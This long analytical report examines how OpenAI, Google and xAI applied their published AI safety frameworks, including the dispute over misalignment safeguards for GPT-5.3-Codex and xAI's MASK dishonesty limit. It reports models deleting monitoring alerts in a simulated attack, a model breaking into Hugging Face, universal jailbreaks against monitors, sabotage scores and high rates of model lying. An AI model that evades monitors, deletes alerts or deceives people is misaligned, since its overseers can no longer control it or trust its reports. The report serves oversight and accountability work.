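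OpenAI studies five other abilities as Research Categories, which do not yet meet those criteria. One is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomy was a main category in the first version of the framework. OpenAI moved it to the Research Categories in April 2025 because it thought its account of the danger was not mature enough, and ten months later it still had no reliable test for long-range autonomy.

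Each tracked category has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level.

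A release decision begins with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask experts for a deeper study. If the model has crossed it, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways severe harm could happen, the measures to prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards.

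OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board may reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process, and OpenAI does not have to give notice of them or get an outsider's agreement.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 commentary on the new version, Zach Stein-Perlman advised readers to assume that OpenAI would do "whatever leadership wants", because he did not expect the group or the board to object successfully. He also noted that the first version had promised independent third-party audits, and said OpenAI had ignored that promise. The second version provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

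### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI had some warning that a model would soon reach the High threshold. In November 2025 it described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier coding model, as very capable in cybersecurity but short of High, and expected rapid progress to continue.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes tests of the model on professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and complete attacks against simulated networks. It was the first model to reach the chosen score on all three tests. On the simulated networks, it succeeded at least once in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered these results necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences of a hardened target. It had no definite proof that the model was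 High, but treated it as such because it could not rule this out.

Because of the rating, OpenAI needed safeguards against misuse before release. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, each of which worked on all the sample requests. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

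The Safety Advisory Group still judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI argued that such attacks would be hard to discover, that it could still detect the people using them, and that it would repair weaknesses quickly. The testers had also attacked only one layer of protection. The decision may have been reasonable, but an outsider could not have known from the published rules whether six successful attacks would delay a release. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI had promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, yet the framework lets OpenAI choose a standard of effectiveness for each safeguard.

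### The disputed rule

The framework also covers the risk of misaligned models being used inside OpenAI. If employees use a model to write code on the company's own systems and the model pursues a goal of its own, hacking ability could help it escape its controls or sabotage research. OpenAI therefore requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, whether or not the public can also use the model.

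OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it did not check each action before the model took it. OpenAI conceded in the system card that the monitoring did not protect against harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report". Gallagher cites this admission, on page 29 of the card, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, a watchdog group. She describes it as an acknowledgement that the measures "may not appear" to meet the standard. The card's wording on the monitoring is more direct than that, but OpenAI did not admit breaking the framework.

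OpenAI added a note explaining why. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High model needed these safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

The Midas Project rejected this explanation. According to Gallagher, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz also rejected it, and both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, expressing the same view. Calvin complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release.

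| Step in the argument | The critics | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When the rule applies | A High rating in cybersecurity and large-scale internal use | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| Main support in the text | The list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy | The description of the risk does mention it |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex qualified | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because it had not shown long-range autonomy |
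| Whether the safeguards were adequate | No, by OpenAI's own account of its monitoring | The rule did not require them |

### Which reading fits the text

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the 2025 framework, in the column describing the risks of a High model, where OpenAI names two dangers. The first is that the model could help criminals carry out many more attacks. The second is that a model that could get around OpenAI's technical controls might, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

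The next column lists the requirements. Security controls apply unconditionally, protections against misuse apply to external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment apply to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI attached conditions to the last two and could easily have added autonomy as a condition for the misalignment safeguards.

An appendix also supports the critics. It lists five claims that OpenAI could establish to meet the misalignment standard, one of which is that the model lacks autonomous capability. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy, no model covered by the rule could use this option.

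The framework's entry on long-range autonomy is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In it, OpenAI suggests a safeguards report on misalignment for an autonomous model with a High rating in any tracked category. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity rule largely repeats this suggestion. But OpenAI labelled the entry only a "potential response", so it may have wanted a firmer version for cybersecurity.

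OpenAI's interpretation fits the purpose of the rule better. The company chooses safeguards by working out how a severe harm could happen, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape or sabotage anything. There is also evidence that the confusion was real. In April 2025, long before the release, Stein-Perlman wrote that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only if the model also had long-range autonomy, and that this was "not clear".

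His best guess was still that the critics' reading is correct, and it is the more natural one. The critics go too far in denying any ambiguity, but the ambiguity is slight and OpenAI created it.

The two readings differ less in practice than the argument suggests, because even under the critics' reading, OpenAI could have satisfied the rule by establishing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy. The difference matters when it is unclear whether a High model can act autonomously. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI must show that the model cannot do so before using it widely, whereas under OpenAI's reading it has no such duty until it finds that the model can.

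### What OpenAI knew about autonomy

Both readings would lead to much the same result if there were a good test for autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or threshold, so it relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks performed through a computer's command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" on these proxies and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

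Some outside evidence supported OpenAI. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on carrying out attacks that required planning over several stages, and the model completed none of them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely acted covertly.

Other results in the same system card were less reassuring. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. In one simulation, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log file, used it to enter the network's monitoring system and deleted the alerts its attack had set off. This shows that the model could interfere with fairly realistic monitoring, but it is not evidence of bad intentions, because OpenAI had asked the model to play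 the attacker. Apollo measured a rise in sabotage ability from 0.75 for GPT-5.2 to 0.88, on a scale that ends at 1, and cautioned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based on a model's inability to do harm.

OpenAI handled uncertainty in opposite ways in the same decision. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that ability, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, even its own reading of the framework would probably have required the safeguards. This objection is more serious than the dispute over wording, and rewriting one sentence would not resolve it.

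### The California allegation

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the Midas Project presented the alleged breach as a violation of state law. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that this was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A developer can choose its own plan and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

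The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Gallagher points to the system card's introduction, where OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating. A reader could take this to include safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI could respond that it meant the safeguards against misuse, which it describes at length in the rest of the card.

The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed, so OpenAI's reading has not been tested legally. An action would be unlikely to hurt the company much financially, since Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation and OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules could still matter to customers and officials.

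Any future case may also have to decide which document binds OpenAI, because the company now has a compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in addition to its Preparedness Framework. If a court accepted a developer's later account of what it had meant by its rules, developers would have a reason to write their rules loosely.

### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI soon applied its High-level cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, and again included a section on misalignment and internal deployment in the system card. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the company had underestimated what the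 model could do.

The incident involved a different model, so it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had been dangerous inside OpenAI. Testing also may not count as "large-scale internal deployment". But safeguards against misalignment exist to prevent this kind of failure, and OpenAI had again used its own estimate of a model's abilities to decide how closely to watch it. Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that the model appeared to have reached the Critical threshold.

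On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework and said that most of it dated from December 2023. The framework's age does not explain the disputed sentence. Stein-Perlman found only one sentence on alignment in the original version, and OpenAI added the rule on internal deployment in 2025.

OpenAI introduced stricter monitoring without waiting for the new text. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that inspects every token, or fragment of text, a model produces. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern becoming apparent. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to evaluations, when either involves tools and a model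 at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. It adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work.

These conditions do not include long-range autonomy, so OpenAI no longer has to determine whether a capable model has it before monitoring that model. The new system may still be too slow to prevent a break-in, since a model can do a lot in half an hour, but it should limit how long a break-in lasts.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the replacement framework was still in preparation on 19 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the company's new model, Astra, Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI had written in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. This was not a promise, but anyone who planned on the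 update coming first would have been wrong.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by 18 November, three months after announcing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that day, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also says that OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. In practice, OpenAI has adopted much of what its critics thought the old rule required. The latest version known to be public still contains the disputed sentence, with no amendment to match the explanation of February 2026.

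In the November post, OpenAI also writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every release that the framework covers. This may be loose phrasing or a reduction in the group's role, and it would take a new framework to clarify which.

### What readers could have predicted

A company building on OpenAI's models could have expected new restrictions once OpenAI rated one of them High in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework lists refusals, monitoring and identity checks as examples of safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI used all three in February 2026.

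The effects on a particular product were harder to foresee. According to *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI's page for software developers, the company routes traffic it considers high-risk to GPT-5.2, a model with less hacking ability. A security firm that had tested its product on GPT-5.3-Codex might therefore receive some answers from a different model. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small share of traffic, but false alarms were likely. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the responses that OpenAI's monitor flagged were risky.

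A regulator could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would test the model, rate it and publish an explanation. The critics rely largely on facts that OpenAI itself disclosed. But a regulator relying on the rule about misalignment would probably have expected stronger controls on internal use than OpenAI had. Outsiders cannot see that use, and the framework gives no one outside the company the power to settle disagreements about which safeguards apply. Asking OpenAI in April 2025 how it planned to test for long-range autonomy would have been most useful, because the answer would have exposed the weakness in its plan ten months before the company had to rely on that plan.

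## Google and xAI on which releases their rules cover

OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when one safeguard had to be in place, while Google and xAI have faced similar complaints about entire releases. In February 2026, Google maintained that its safety framework did not require a new assessment of a much stronger version of Gemini. Six months earlier, xAI had released a model that failed a test in xAI's own framework, arguing that few people would use the model as a general assistant.

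### Google's trigger for a new assessment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the company's framework, from May 2024 to April 2026. All four centre on Critical Capability Levels, Google's name for its capability thresholds. In version 3.0, which applied in February 2026, the main thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and the automation of AI research.

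A company that updates its models every few weeks cannot repeat every test each time, so it needs a rule for when to retest. In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time their effective compute grew sixfold. Google later dropped this measure. Under version 3.0 (2025), the company assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside Google, and reassesses a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

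Google decides whether a version qualifies by running its own capability tests, including tests of reasoning and coding. It does not say how large an increase must be to count as material. It can also skip any step of an assessment if the previous assessment "is still appropriate". An outsider who knows the benchmark scores can argue that a gain was material, but to judge whether the previous assessment still held, they would need to know how close the earlier model had come to a threshold.

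The trigger matters because Google's early-warning tests depend on it. Google sets alert scores below its dangerous levels. As with Anthropic's original safety buffer, these scores give warning only if the company tests again before a model has passed both the alert score and the dangerous level.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had already faced criticism over which releases its rules cover. On 25 March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" version, and it published a model card about three weeks later. In the meantime, a Google executive told TechCrunch that there was no card yet because the company considered the release experimental. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), last updated on 9 May, promised a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. People were already using the model, so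 the "experimental" label delayed the published evidence without reducing their exposure to any risk.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul summit commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them. The Seoul text calls for transparency about risk assessments but sets no deadline for publishing them, so the parliamentarians had a better case on the spirit of the pledge than on its wording. A rule requiring a model card on the first day of public access, whatever the developer called the release, would have settled the dispute.

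### The Deep Think update

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model spends longer working on hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* notes that ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the scores. Part of the gap probably comes from the extra working time, because the lower score is for ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, not the previous version of Deep Think.

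The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had run "additional safety evaluations" confirming that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes it as "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series".

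Gallagher inferred from this timing that the updated Deep Think had been running on an entirely new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation.

Later evidence supports her account of which model it was. The benchmark table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now labels the February version "Gemini 3.1 Deep Think". Google could have renamed it afterwards, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the update was a way of running Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that Google corrected its first statement. So the spokesperson's original reason for relying on the old evaluations was almost certainly wrong.

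It is less clear that Google released the model without adequate tests. The company says it ran extra tests, and Mowshowitz understood that it would share them shortly. Outsiders could not tell at launch whether those tests amounted to the full assessment described in the framework. The trigger also only requires Google to carry out an assessment, so it may have done one without publishing it. None of this evidence suggests that the model had reached a dangerous level.

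After correcting itself, Google still held that its framework had not required the additional tests. But Google lists reasoning among the abilities it measures when deciding whether to reassess a model, and it is hard to see what would count as a material increase if a rise of 53.5 percentage points on abstract puzzles does not. The best argument for Google's view is that puzzle scores are weak evidence of a model's abilities in weapons or hacking, so the earlier assessment could still have been appropriate.

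Google's past practice also suggested that Deep Think would get its own assessment. In 2025, Google DeepMind published its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* separately from the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think's advantage over Pro was smaller then. For example, it scored 34.8% against Pro's 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, it said Deep Think was still undergoing safety testing before full release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

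Google revised the framework two months after the update, and version 3.1 (Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026) took effect without a press release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a researcher at GovAI, explains that the revision introduces "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new version has gained enough capability to need further work. The researcher found the process easier to understand than before. But Google still relies on internal judgement, involves outsiders only "as needed", and does not identify who can block a release or what happens when its teams disagree. The clearer procedure should make an update like Deep Think harder to overlook, but the public will still learn the assessment's result only if Google publishes it.

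### xAI's late framework

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed the Seoul commitments, under which its safety framework was due by a summit in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft that month, but Gallagher found that the draft consisted largely of placeholders. The complete version came in August, six months late.

xAI released its flagship model, Grok 4, in July, before it had finished its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI published no safety report with the model, even though it had promised at Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and be open about their risks. The full article, reposted by Today Headline, quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's rival Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. xAI published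 a model card for Grok 4 on 20 August, the same day as its framework.

Unusually, the framework that xAI (2025) published that day set numeric limits on release. xAI could deploy a model only if the model answered no more than about 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 1 in 2. xAI treated dishonesty as a warning sign that people could lose control of a model.

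A clause at the end of the document weakened both limits. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of a particular kind of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identified. Its example was giving trusted users a model with dangerous hacking abilities if doing so would help defenders more than attackers.

### How MASK measures lying

MASK tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs, because a false answer can be an honest mistake. Ren, Hendrycks (xAI's adviser) and colleagues introduced the test in *The MASK Benchmark* and released 1,000 scenarios for it.

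The test has three steps. First, testers give the model a reason to lie, for example by asking it to write a press statement for a company that wants to deny a product recall. Next, in a separate conversation without that pressure, they ask the model directly whether the company recalled the product. Finally, they compare the two answers. The model has lied if it holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it in the press statement.

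dishonesty rate = questions on which the model contradicts a consistent belief ÷ all questions

The rate can understate how readily a model lies because the denominator includes every question. If a model has a consistent belief on 700 of the 1,000 questions and contradicts it on 430, its dishonesty rate is 43%, even though it lied on 61% of the questions where it had a consistent belief. Vague or evasive answers also do not count as lies.

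The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Ren and colleagues found that an instruction to always be honest improved honesty by about 12%, though the models still lied in many cases. xAI, which has separately promised to publish its system prompts, tested at least one later model on MASK with the system prompt it would use in customers' conversations. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure the product people use, but xAI can then change the score without retraining the model.

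### Grok Code Fast 1 and the score of 71.9%

The first clear breach came six days after xAI published its limit on dishonesty, as measured by MASK. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a small, fast coding model, far above that limit. xAI released the model anyway, and several popular coding tools offered it for free.

In the card, xAI acknowledged that the rate was higher than Grok 4's and suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, because it had taught the model to answer every request that showed no clear harmful intent. xAI was not seriously concerned about the result because the model was for coding and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. xAI did not mention the limit or invoke the clause on benefits.

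This explanation has some merit. xAI ran MASK without the tools the model normally uses to edit files and run programs, so the score is weak evidence of whether the model lies about its code. Grok Code Fast 1 was also weaker than Grok 4 on all the tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking that xAI reported. On one set of hacking challenges, it succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

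But *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from September 2025, pointed out that the framework contained no exception for a model's expected use. Earlier in the card, xAI had said it ran the general safety tests because customers could use the model for general chat. That is compatible with its statement about expected use only if general use stays rare, which xAI could expect but did not ensure.

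Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger with coding agents. This is plausible, because an agent that misreports what it did to a company's files could cause more trouble than a chatbot that gives a false answer. xAI could have created an exception for coding models and named a more suitable test for them. Instead, it tested the model and only then explained why the result did not matter.

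Later models scored just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* page gives a dishonesty rate of 47% for Grok 4 Fast. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) reports dishonesty rates of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, and 46% for the version that does not. Gallagher mistakenly describes the 49% as an honesty rate. Both versions of Grok 4.1 had higher dishonesty rates than Grok 4, which scored 43%.

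### How the limit disappeared

xAI (2025) revised its framework on 30 December 2025 to comply with California's law on safety frameworks, which was about to take effect. The company kept the clause on benefits and the MASK limit, which had been voluntary but became part of a plan that the law required xAI to follow.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on a "modified version" of MASK but did not explain the modification, which makes this result harder to interpret than the previous one. The result covered only the mode in which a single copy of the model does the work. xAI gave no result for the multi-agent mode because MASK replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions for each subagent. That is a sensible technical reason, but it meant that one of the model's two modes had no published score on a test that was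 still a condition of deployment.

xAI (2026) removed the limit in a new version of the framework that took effect on 30 June. This version has no numeric limits on release at all, so the rule about restricted questions on biology and chemistry also disappeared. xAI must still find a model's risks acceptable before releasing it, but the decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The company refers to risk tiers without setting out what they are.

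xAI still runs a version of the test. For xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, from August 2026, it changed the grading so that a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The dishonesty rate was 1.90% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The change is defensible, since an actor reading a villain's lines is not lying. However, xAI published no score for these models under the original grading, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall from 49% came from more honest models and how much from the new method.

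### Three ways to define a new model

A developer can require a new assessment when a release has a new name, took much more computing power to train, or performs better on tests. The table applies each of these triggers to the two disputed releases, using Google's original threshold of a sixfold increase for compute.

| Trigger | Deep Think, February 2026 | Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
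| New name | No, until Google announced Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later | Yes |
| Sixfold increase in training compute | Probably not, though Google has published no figure | Probably not, since it is a small model |
| Measured gain in ability | Yes, 84.6% against 31.1% on ARC-AGI-2 | No, weaker than Grok 4 on the dangerous abilities xAI tested |

A model's name is the easiest trigger for an assessment to observe, but the developer chooses it. A rule based on names alone would therefore let a developer postpone an assessment by postponing an announcement, which would be a weakness whether or not Google intended it.

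Training compute is harder to manipulate, but developers rarely publish it. It also doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a finished model work for longer, as Deep Think does. The boundaries between models can also be unclear. In its December framework, xAI gives September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, so outsiders can't tell from the dates how much training the models shared. TechDevNotes' *Grok Code Fast 1* describes the coding model as built from scratch on a lightweight design, which suggests it needed much less computing power than Grok 4.

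Of the three triggers, a measured gain in ability best fits the purpose of an assessment, and it is the only one that clearly covers Deep Think. However, it depends on the choice of test, and it can miss a model that behaves worse without being more capable. Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 in the areas that worried xAI, but its dishonesty rate was about 29 points higher.

The most reliable rule would therefore require a new assessment whenever any of the three triggers applied, or when a safety score got markedly worse. Its main drawback would be extra work on harmless updates, which a developer could limit by running a short set of tests first. xAI's June 2026 framework is a partial version of this rule. xAI promises a full assessment at least once a year and lists occasions for smaller ones, such as an updated model, a serious incident or a new use that materially increases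 risk. But it says only that it "may" run the smaller ones, so a reader cannot count on one after any particular release. European rules contain their own triggers for updating a safety report.

### What a numeric limit gains and invites

Anyone could see that xAI's 71.9% exceeded its limit of 50%. Gallagher's case against Google required a benchmark score, two replies from a spokesperson and the release of another model a week later, and it still depended on the meaning of "material". The MASK scenarios are public, so outsiders could also run the test on any model that xAI sells access to. An operator could use the result when choosing a model, and a regulator could ask about the gap without first arguing over what the rule meant.

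This advantage gives developers a reason to choose a limit that is easy to meet. xAI set its limit at 50% when its flagship model scored 43%, so the limit did not affect that model. Few careless developers would object to a limit that lets a model lie almost half the time. MASK may also measure the wrong thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that it has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", since a model could be honest under social pressure and still be dangerous in other ways.

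A sharp cut-off also makes small differences look important. If the 1,000 scenarios are treated as a random sample, a score of 49% means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 52%. A developer could also repeat a test until it got the result it wanted. A model with an even chance of passing each independent run would pass at least one of three runs 87.5% of the time. There is no evidence that xAI did this with Grok 4.1, but its framework did not specify how many runs xAI would make or which one would count.

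A developer could prevent much of this by fixing the version of the test, the system prompt and the number of runs in advance, and by requiring the whole margin of error to fall below the limit. Under that rule, Grok 4.1 Thinking would have failed and the version that answers directly would have narrowly passed. Google could also set a numerical threshold, for instance by promising to reassess any version that gains more than 10 points on a benchmark chosen in advance. That would sometimes require it to reassess a model that had only become better at puzzles, but it would no longer have to explain whether a gain of more than 50 points was material.

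## Staged releases of Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

The complaints against Google and xAI concerned models the companies had already released. A staged release lets a developer put off part of the decision to release a model. OpenAI introduced the practice for language models in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version in February and larger ones in May and August, then released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw one after publishing it.

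In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI staged the release of hosted models that were unusually good at hacking. Customers lost access to one Anthropic model within days of its launch.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at the start of April but did not put it on sale. It gave access to organisations that defend widely used software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

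Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. It said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

Partners could use the model quite freely. *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's digest of the system card, explains that classifiers (automated detectors) monitored for misuse but did not block what partners did. This makes sense, because a defender probing its own software sends much the same requests as an attacker. It also means that Anthropic relied heavily on having chosen its partners well.

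Everyone else could only read about the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the system card was Anthropic's first for a model it was not offering commercially, and that Anthropic announced no plans to sell it. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, quotes Anthropic's longer-term goal of letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". An operator could expect a public model of similar strength but had no release date to plan around.

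Anthropic next invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, which would roughly quadruple the programme. In the week of 8 June, it launched two models. The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 was open to all users, while only Glasswing partners could use the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.

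GPT-2's staged release ended with everyone getting the same model, whereas Anthropic's produced a public model and a restricted one, and the restricted line has continued. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page with notes on earlier versions, gives Mythos 5's capabilities as the reason for restricting access to it and states a goal of opening it more broadly. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, still went only to a small set of vetted organisations. The recipients of each of these models are easier to trace than the findings that persuaded Anthropic to widen access.

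### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The government cited national security, but its letter gave no specific details.

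Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because it had no reliable way to exclude only foreign nationals (McCann, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026). The US government had not ordered a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026).

Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed this and wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). His explanation was barely more specific than the original letter. McCann reports that the models returned with new safeguards and changes to access, which suggests that the government was at least partly worried about how Anthropic protected the models.

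Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The suspension therefore lasted 18 days if counted to the announcement, or 19 if counted to the model’s return. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations, after government approval.

Nobody could have foreseen the suspension from Anthropic's safety framework, because the government, not Anthropic, made the decision. The government's published process was little help either. The executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit models for voluntary testing before general release, whereas the directive ten days later was compulsory and came after the release.

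Operators had a few hours' warning at most. Anthropic's other models kept working, so a company that had an older Claude model ready could switch to it, but one that had moved everything to Fable had no replacement ready. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check the nationality of AI users.

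### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI first publicised Astra for its ability in mathematics. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that on 2 August OpenAI announced that the unreleased model had solved ten long-standing problems, at a cost of about $2,000 each. Five days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) warned that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before.

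Without waiting for proof, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted through tools, including training and evaluation. It also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. OpenAI had been similarly cautious in February, when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High because it could not rule that level out.

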